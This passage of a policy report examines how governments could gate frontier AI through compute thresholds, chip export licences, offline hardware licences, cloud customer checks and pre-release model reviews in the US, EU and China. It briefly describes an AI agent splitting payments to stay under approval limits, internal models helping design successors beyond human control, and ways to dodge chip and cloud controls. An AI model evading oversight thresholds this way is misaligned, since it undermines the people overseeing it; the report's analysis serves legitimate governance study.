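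Data centre owners could measure the capacity for running agents, but FLOP per second is the wrong unit because this capacity also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A limit in FLOP per second would therefore have allowed about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start.

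The remaining option is to base the rule on what the model is about to do, regardless of which model it is, as a bank does when it checks an agent's payment. Nobody knows the full consequences of an action beforehand, so the rule has to use something visible, such as the amount of the payment. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could not serve as a trigger because it depends on consequences, including more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident.

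Agents could also split an action into pieces. If only payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent could make 100 payments of $9,900 and move $990,000 without asking. A bank can prevent this, at least for its own accounts, by limiting the running total. Some harmful actions, such as a campaign of persuasive messages, may contain no single step that looks important enough to check.

### Four thresholds compared

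The fourth text in the table, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

| Text | Trigger | What follows | Who can change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification and extra safety duties | European Commission |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published reports and, for large developers, a safety framework | State legislature, with yearly advice |
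| Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary review | Director of the NSA |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Compulsory participation in federal testing | Secretary of Energy, if Congress approves |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to a gate. Nobody could deploy a covered model without joining the testing programme and handing over materials such as code and weights on request, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require a good test result, so a developer could still release a model after an alarming report.

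### Models that never leave the company

If approval is required only at public release, a company can use the model itself first. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic made substantial use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before deployment. A company could also keep its best model in-house permanently and sell only weaker ones.

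Internal models may be more dangerous than the versions customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request, and internal systems that can edit experimental code or start training runs. Researchers worry most about the use of internal models for AI research, because a model that helps design its successor could speed up progress until people no longer understand or control the result. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If a regulator first looked when a company wanted to release the successor, the earlier model would already have helped design it.

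The four texts treat internal use unevenly. SB 53 defines deployment as giving a third party access. It requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. Their safety frameworks must also cover decisions to use a model "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define "extensively". Pistillo considers it an open question how far the EU Act applies to internal use. The Act covers some systems that companies put into service for their own use, but it exempts those made and used solely for scientific research and development, which companies might claim includes AI research. The US executive order sets its review period before a planned release to outside partners, so models kept in-house don't go through that review.

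Kwon and Casper argue that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could be enforced only against external release. The bill's text seems to go further, because it covers developers once they take steps to start a training run, and its daily fine also applies to refusing to take part in testing. But its ban on deployment wouldn't stop internal use, since it defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody.

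A law could require approval before training or before the first internal use. First internal use is hard to define because companies change internal models continuously, without numbered versions. The rule would have to name the changes that require fresh approval, such as a set amount of further training or giving the model permission to start training runs. Internal use is also harder for outsiders to notice than training compute, because users and journalists can't complain or write about a model they have never heard of.

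### Using compute to decide which models to test

A compute threshold can flag models early, but it catches too many of them. Capability tests are more accurate but may come too late. A regulator can use the compute threshold to decide which models must be tested. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* supports a version of this, in which the threshold changes over time and is supplemented by capability benchmarks.

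Suppose 200 models exceed the compute threshold and a full review costs $5 million (the prices here are invented). Reviewing them all would cost $1 billion. If every model first took a $100,000 short test and only 20 went on to full review, the total would be $120 million, with $20 million for the tests and $100 million for the reviews. The saving is worthwhile only if the short test is good at catching dangerous models, because any that pass it would escape the full review.

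Such a system can set a low compute threshold, because briefly testing a harmless model is better than leaving a dangerous one untested. To catch distilled models, the regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to call in a smaller model when evidence suggests it is dangerous. Developers would give notice before a large run, test the model at intervals during training, and wait for a decision before using it for AI research. These steps would delay even harmless models, so the short test would need a deadline.

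## Gating chips and cloud computing

An outsider can control an AI chip when its maker sells it, while it runs, or when its owner rents it out. Governments already license sales. Engineers have designed chips that would stop working without outside permission, but these designs are still at the research stage. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

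### How an export licence works

An American company that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. The application names the product, the buyer, the destination and the intended use. Commerce reviews it with other departments, such as Defense and State, under a policy BIS has published for that kind of sale. The policy may be a presumption of denial, which means officials expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, or case-by-case review, which has no default answer.

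The seller may not ship until BIS grants the licence, so the sale cannot go ahead if BIS does not respond. This meets B.'s test for an external gate. But the officials judge the buyer and the stated purpose, and after delivery they can only withhold future shipments.

### US licensing rules in late 2026

The rules depend on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. In January 2026, BIS (2026) switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on a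 vendor's blog, lists the conditions on these sales, including a 25% tariff, a cap on volume and third-party testing.

The licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

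BIS widened the controls again on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because BIS thinks chips may be diverted from those countries. Qualifying buyers with a US parent company are exempt, but the seller must report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need.

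The United States has twice considered licensing chips almost everywhere. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in the Biden administration's last days, would have sorted countries into tiers and also controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. News reports in March 2026 described a new draft rule for worldwide licensing, but the November rule is narrower because it depends on particular countries and on where a customer is headquartered.

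Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 8 December the House had added the act to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

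### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with exported chips after delivery. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to carry a security mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. Commerce could choose software, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic inspection. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives the department considerable room to accept a weak mechanism.

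The toughest option would make a chip signal its location when it comes online. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, remembers Nvidia staff telling him in a discussion of the technical questions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked. As a co-sponsor, Foster isn't neutral, but he describes a specific conversation with people who would know.

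If a chip were diverted, this version of the act would produce evidence that BIS could use when the same buyer next applied for a licence, but it would not stop the chip from working. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would be an external gate on chip use, and offline licensing is one way to build it.

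### An offline licence, step by step

An offline licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops working or slows down. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, see it as a tool for when the risks justify it, or for dealing with less trusted buyers. Designs differ, but a typical one would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores the gatekeeper's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. A public key can check a signature but can't create one.
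2. When the owner wants a licence, the chip generates a fresh random number. The owner sends it to the gatekeeper along with the chip's identity.
3. If the gatekeeper agrees, it signs a message containing the identity, the random number and an allowance, such as a number of operations.
4. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the random number. A licence for another chip fails this check, and so does an old licence that the owner tries to use twice.
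5. A counter inside the chip reduces the allowance as the chip works.
6. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. The owner can ask for another licence before then, and the gatekeeper can refuse by simply not signing one.

The chip never has to connect to the internet, since the owner could carry the request and the reply on a memory stick. Counting operations is also safer than using a date, because a clock needs continuous power and the owner controls the power. But an idle chip keeps its allowance, so a thief could store licensed chips for a year and then run them.

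James Petrie has designed a version that spreads the check across the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes small security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and able to block essential functions. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of circuits instead of one, but no single sealed casing would protect them.

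An offline licence does well on B.'s questions, because the chip cannot run without an outside decision and eventually stops if the gatekeeper doesn't respond. But the licence only gives permission to run the chip, which can't detect whether it is being used to forecast the weather or train a dangerous model. A gatekeeper that wanted to control training runs would have to ask the chip's owner about them at each renewal and find a way to check the answers.

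### How long a licence should last

The longer the licence, the more computing a thief can do with stolen chips. At the speed used earlier, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A thief who diverts 1,000 chips just after their owner has renewed the licences gets 30,000 chip-days if the licences last 30 days, about 1% of the run, and 365,000 if they last a year, about 13%. With 10,000 chips, the thief gets about 10% of the run from 30-day licences and more than a whole run from one-year licences.

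Short licences make the owner more dependent on the gatekeeper. If owners renewed at the last moment and the gatekeeper went down for a week, about 23% of chips on 30-day licences would stop, compared with about 2% of those on one-year licences. Short licences also mean more renewals, but computers can handle these easily. A data centre with 100,000 chips would renew about 3,300 licences a day if each lasted 30 days, and about 270 if each lasted a year.

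Letting owners renew ten days early would prevent most of these stoppages. A diverted chip could then keep working for up to 40 days, so 1,000 of them would supply about 1.4% of the run instead of 1%. That small increase is worth accepting to avoid outages, and a term of about a month looks much better than a year. Neither term helps in an emergency, though, because a gatekeeper that decides to withdraw approval may have to wait weeks for the chips to stop.

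### Location checks, network limits and flexible guarantees

To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. A fast enough reply to a server in Singapore would therefore prove that a chip is not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. It would not show whether the chip is in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia.

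The method works only if the chip's signing key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a machine near the server while the chip ran in another country. A location check only supplies information, but a gatekeeper could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that failed it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such checks could reduce the need for export controls, because a government that knew where chips were could allow sales to countries it would otherwise worry about.

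A limit on networking could restrict large training runs without affecting smaller work. Chips training a frontier model constantly exchange results over very fast links. If the chips encrypted these links and connected only to approved chips, a regulator could cap the size of a cluster. With a cap of 256 chips, for example, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about 31 years. The cap would do little to limit inference, since a company could run thousands of agents on many small clusters. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

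Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would allow more detailed rules. In this design, a second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors every instruction and data transfer. It could count the operations in a training run without counting any twice, and block the run when it reached a limit. The gatekeeper could later change the rule without replacing the chip, but whoever could update the rules would have great power over the chip's owner. A sealed enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but the whole design depends on that one processor, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip down.

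### How ready these methods are

| Method | What a refusal would stop | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Delivery of chips | In use | No control after delivery |
| Location check | Renewal for a chip in the wrong place | Disputed between Foster and the industry | Stolen keys, nearby borders |
| Network limit | Large training runs | Needs research | Training over slow connections |
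| Offline licence | All use after the allowance ends | Needs research | Tampering, stored chips |
| Flexible guarantee | Work that breaks a set rule | Needs research | Unknown effect on speed |

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester examined 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). Ansari's main criticism is that policy proposals treat very different ideas as equally practical, mostly because their writers don't work on hardware. The mechanisms an international treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are the least developed. Ansari classes metering, which an offline licence depends on, as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

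Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If Congress ordered the work at the start of 2027, the gate would become effective between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The estimate is based on public information, and Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia suggests that companies may be further along in private.

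Chips already installed are a bigger problem than that timetable implies, because better training methods will make them more useful even as they age and break. At the slowest rate in Barnett's range, the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, or about 420-fold in five and a half years. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need about 6,900 chip-days, so 1,000 unlicensed H100s could train it in a week. The trend may not last that long, but even a much slower one would leave the old chips dangerous.

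Some installed chips could support a weaker version of the controls. The H100 already has counters that record its operations and data transfers, and engineers could adapt them to enforce a limit. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but also the easiest to defeat, because Nvidia built the counters for finding faults and software can access them. It might be enough for a domestic rule that cloud companies don't want to break, but it would not stop a government that wanted to get around the limit.

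The paper also argues that chips only need to show evidence of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, rather than be tamper-proof. This is a reasonable standard for a treaty with regular inspections, but it is much less satisfactory for an offline licence, because evidence of tampering does not stop the chip from running.

### Objections to remote disablement

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors. He argued mainly that any built-in way to disable a chip gives attackers a target, and that hospitals and other essential services would suffer if someone exploited it. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws. He also rejected the comparison with remote locking on phones, because phone owners choose and control that feature.

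An offline licence partly answers the security argument. The chip accepts no shutdown command, so an attacker cannot switch off a data centre by sending one. To stop the chips, the attacker would have to block renewals for weeks, and the owner would notice. Someone who stole the gatekeeper's signing key could issue false licences, which would defeat the gate but would not shut down hospitals. Flaws in the checking circuit could still disable chips by accident, and they would be hard to repair because the circuit is permanent hardware.

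Chip companies already have much of this power. Modern chips load only low-level software that carries the maker's signature, so customers rely on Nvidia not to sign something harmful. A licence would make them depend on a second party as well. To reduce the risk, a design could require signatures from, say, three of five independent bodies, so that no single thief or official could authorise a chip. But any three of the five could then stop every chip by refusing to sign.

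Reber's argument from consent is harder to answer, because a gate is supposed to work against the owner's wishes. Supporters have to defend the gate openly as a public restriction on private property. They can point out that tracking chips doesn't require disabling them, and that the March version of the Chip Security Act requires only tracking.

China objects mainly to who would hold the power. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors. A year later, when Congress moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

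China does not want its data centres to depend on American permission, even if the system is perfectly secure, so encryption and key management don't meet this objection. Shared control under a treaty might. Without a treaty, Chinese buyers have a strong reason to switch to Chinese chips, which the United States would not control. Ansari counts such concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to governing compute. A licence requirement is therefore most dependable for American and allied data centres, where governments already have other ways to enforce their rules.

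### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A cloud company can already refuse a customer without new hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data centres from theft. As record keepers, they keep customer information that a regulator may need. As verifiers, they check whether customers are telling the truth about their work. As enforcers, they withhold computing power from customers who break the rules. Only enforcement can gate access to computing power, but a provider needs the records and checks to know whom to refuse.

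Most of this work starts with a know-your-customer check, which requires a seller to establish who a customer is before serving them. For computing power, that would mean finding out who ultimately owns the customer's company, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Banks have made such checks for decades. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as technically simple for a single provider and achievable in the near term. Coordination among providers is harder, because a customer refused by one can go to another or split the work among several.

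Suppose a rule requires a permit for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cloud provider could send a warning when a customer had used half that amount and stop service at the limit if the customer had no permit. But if the customer split the run equally between two providers, each would record fewer than 35 million chip-hours and neither would stop it. To detect this, a central body would have to add up usage across providers and recognise the same customer under different company names.

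### What a provider can learn without reading the work

Providers already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. They need this information to bill customers and detect fraud, and they can collect it without reading the customer's data or code. Thousands of connected chips running near full power for two months look like a large training run, even if the customer describes the work as something else.

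Classifiers trained on such measurements can make the judgment more precise. They have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, according to Ansari's paper. That result comes from a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested what happens when customers try to disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads the training across providers.

A classifier that detects AI training with 95% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. The provider could avoid many of these false alarms by classifying only the largest jobs, which are few enough that staff can ask the customers about them.

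A provider can use these records to apply a threshold based on training compute without reading anything else. To apply a rule based on dangerous capabilities, it would need access to the model or a decision from someone who had tested it.

### From customer checks to the November rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reporting duty. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump signed in 2021, but the government has since concentrated on export law.

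Export law left a large gap. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold such access to Chinese companies.

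The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by bringing remote use under export controls. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, Introl reports, but did not include it among the three chip bills it later added to the defence bill. In June 2026 two House members introduced a milder Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports might help investigators, but a provider could choose not to report and keep serving the customer, so the bill would not gate access.

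BIS issued its own rule in November without waiting for Congress. The rule mostly keeps the 2009 position but controls the chips inside the data centre. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A cluster of that size would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers far more than frontier training.

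The rule also covers some chips already installed. A data centre that was serving such customers above the threshold before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because the penalty affects future exports, a data centre that needs no more American chips has less to lose by ignoring the deadline. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements could be challenged.

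BIS tried to stop companies from splitting their use across data centres. It counted sites together if they shared resources and worked as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster already advise operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could also rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at every one. Those 7,000 chips could run many agents, although the customer would struggle to train one large model across them.

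The requirement applies only if the company has "knowledge" of the customer's use. Under export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, and companies can't escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to check their customers but, unlike the 2024 proposal, doesn't set out a procedure for doing so. Much of the checking will happen abroad and depend partly on local governments. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that Malaysia is preparing an advisory for its data centre operators.

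### When the provider has a stake in the developer

The cloud companies with the most computing power are closely tied to the developers they would have to refuse. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI in 2025, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. All three also train their own models. Whether such a provider is outside the operation depends on whose model is involved and who makes the decision.

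Google's cloud division would not be an outside reviewer of a training run by Google DeepMind. Amazon would be formally more independent in reviewing Anthropic, because Anthropic can't approve its own request or force Amazon to supply the chips. But Amazon would lose money by refusing. In a hypothetical case, a provider rents $10 billion of computing a year to a developer and owns 20% of it. Refusing a three-month run could cost the provider $2.5 billion in rent, and if the delay reduced the developer's value by $10 billion, the provider would lose another $2 billion. A provider in this position would need a very strong reason to refuse.

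A provider that sells a competing model may have the opposite motive. It could gain customers by delaying a rival's training run on safety grounds, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the concern was honest. B.'s test doesn't detect either problem because it covers only where authority lies, and a provider outside the operation can still judge it poorly.

These conflicts matter less if a regulator decides on each large run and the provider only checks that the customer has a permit. The November rule works partly this way, because the data centre applies for a licence and BIS decides whether to grant it. But according to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

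A permit system would also require developers that own their data centres to apply to the regulator. But no separate cloud provider could refuse them access to the chips if they lacked a permit, so the regulator could enforce the rule only by inspection. That is weaker than enforcement by a provider, and it is the best argument for eventually building the permit check into the chip.

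## Reviewing a model before release

Controls on chips and cloud computing affect who can train a model, but they give a government almost no information about what the finished model can do. A release review tests the model itself before the public can use it. The reviews that governments and companies have set up or proposed follow similar steps and differ most in what happens when the reviewer objects.

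### The steps of a review

A full review would go like this:

1. The developer notifies the reviewer that a model is coming, early enough for the reviewer to prepare tests and free up staff.
2. The developer gives the reviewer access. Sending queries to a model over the internet is enough to test its behaviour, but a reviewer who wants to know how the developer trained or monitors it also needs documents and staff to question.
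3. The reviewer runs tests. Some measure dangerous skills such as hacking, and others try to get past the safeguards.
4. The reviewer makes a finding about how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.
5. The reviewer proposes conditions, such as a stronger filter on biology questions or a small group of first customers.
6. Someone decides whether the release may go ahead.
7. The developer returns for another review when the model changes.

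The last step is hard because developers update their models constantly. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require a new system card, a public document about a model's abilities and safety tests, when a company releases a model materially more capable than any it has already released, or a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. The second condition matters because a company can make a model much more dangerous just by removing a filter.

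Small updates could still escape review. Suppose a 10% improvement on some test counts as material. Five updates of 8% each would make the model 47% better, but none would trigger a review if the developer compared each version with the one before. Anthropic's wording has this weakness because it is based on comparing a new model with those already on the market. It would be better to compare the new model with the last version the reviewer examined.

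### A reviewer who can only advise

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough experts and equipment. CAISI would then recommend ways to reduce the risk, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

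This is not an external gate by B.'s test, because a developer could release the model after a bad finding or no finding at all. But CAISI's advice would be published, so the developer couldn't ignore a warning quietly. That would strengthen liability, because a developer that released a model against the advice would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken due care. Liability still wouldn't cover a trillion-dollar disaster, because the developer couldn't pay the damages.

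The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that because of the deadline, the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate models. If five developers each released six covered models a year and a CAISI team needed a month to evaluate each one, two teams could evaluate only 24 of the 30. Developers could release the other six without an evaluation.

The institute also warns that Congress could remove state rules before the federal review works. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which Congress could do in a single vote, but reliable tests for loss of control, or for AI that improves itself, could take years to develop.

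OpenAI proposes one real barrier. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a reason to cooperate, but it would not stop them from selling an unevaluated model to everyone else.

California, New York and Illinois give no one the power to block a release on the basis of a review. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. California's SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the same day it releases the model, which leaves officials no time to study the report first.

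US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bipartisan bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment, and security testing for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As described, the bill is closer to OpenAI's plan than to a power to refuse a model's release.

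### Blocking a model after an outside assessment

Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting these criteria.

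Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the full risk report, have access to the company's most capable models and be able to question the company. It would then publish its own review. The developer generally could not restrict the review's contents except to protect confidential information.

A government agency could step in if the developer skipped the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also step in if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards running. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could require the developer to restrict a model already in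 use.

The framework is more tentative than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. Anthropic presents the blocking power as a set of options and says governments could start with something lighter. One option would make the agency go to court for every remedy. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under that option, if every report was in order, the agency could block a model only after the developer or the evaluator had found it too dangerous, so a private company would effectively decide whether a model could be blocked.

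That makes the choice of evaluator very important. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. It would also like a government agency to eventually be able to do the evaluations itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government evaluation might be faster and more independent than building a private industry to assess about five companies.

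Under Anthropic's scheme, a developer in good standing could release a model without anyone's permission. The agency would usually act after release, and only a company under a ban would face an external gate. This works tolerably well for companies like Anthropic that keep their models on servers they control, but badly for open-weight models, because people could download the weights before the agency acted.

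Anthropic may also be willing to accept a different law in practice. Its framework opposes overriding state law unless the federal replacement is at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. But a draft bill by the company leaked in October, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

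### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If the NSA's director decides it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.

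The model would then go to "trusted partners" before the public. According to the text in the Federal Register, the government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners might include companies that run power grids or banks. The public may therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

The benchmark determines which models enter the review, but the order sets no standard for passing the review. The order also gives no one the power to refuse a release, since it disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance. Under another clause, it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose review dragged on could not use the order to demand an answer.

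The Congressional Research Service sees gaps in this arrangement. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. Government systems that hold sensitive details about the most capable models would also become a target for hackers.

The government may have more power in practice than the order gives it. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory preapproval. In June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers who saw this have good reason to treat such requests as compulsory. Both Ball and the Center for American Progress now describe the system as, in effect, licensing.

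On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In mid-October it was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). By early November the White House's cyber office had refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework appears to have stayed secret into December, so outsiders can't check what reviewers do when a model does badly.

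### Registration in China and recall in the European Union

China already requires approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and a registration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. These rules cover most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The total is surely much higher now. The agency announces registrations but not refusals, so these numbers don't show how often it rejects a service.

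A 2024 technical standard describes how companies should test their models for the assessment. They draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A model could therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable if the answers are insulting but would be far too many if they explained how to make a virus.

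The standard deals largely with content, including political content. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may produce. It fears American officials could likewise demand concessions in return for approving a model. China's example shows that a government can make hundreds of services wait for permission, but it is much weaker evidence that such a review can detect catastrophic risks.

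The European Union lets developers release their models first. The European Commission can then evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer decides whether to release a model. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice, in which the developer itself assesses the risks. A later recall by the European Commission would have little effect on open-weight models.

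Of the designs below, only China's registration fails closed.

| Design | Can the reviewer refuse? | If the reviewer never answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | Developer may release after the deadline | Proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Agency or court can block models after a listed violation | Developer may release | Proposal |
| Executive Order 14409 | The order gives no such power | The order does not prevent release | In force, framework unpublished |
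| California's SB 53 | No | No review before release | In force |
| EU AI Act | Commission can restrict or recall a released model | Developer may release | In force |
| China's registration | Yes | Service stays closed to the public | In force |

### What METR found

A reviewer who can block a model's release needs good enough evidence to justify approving it. METR has published some of the most detailed outside reviews of frontier models, and they show how hard this evidence is to get.

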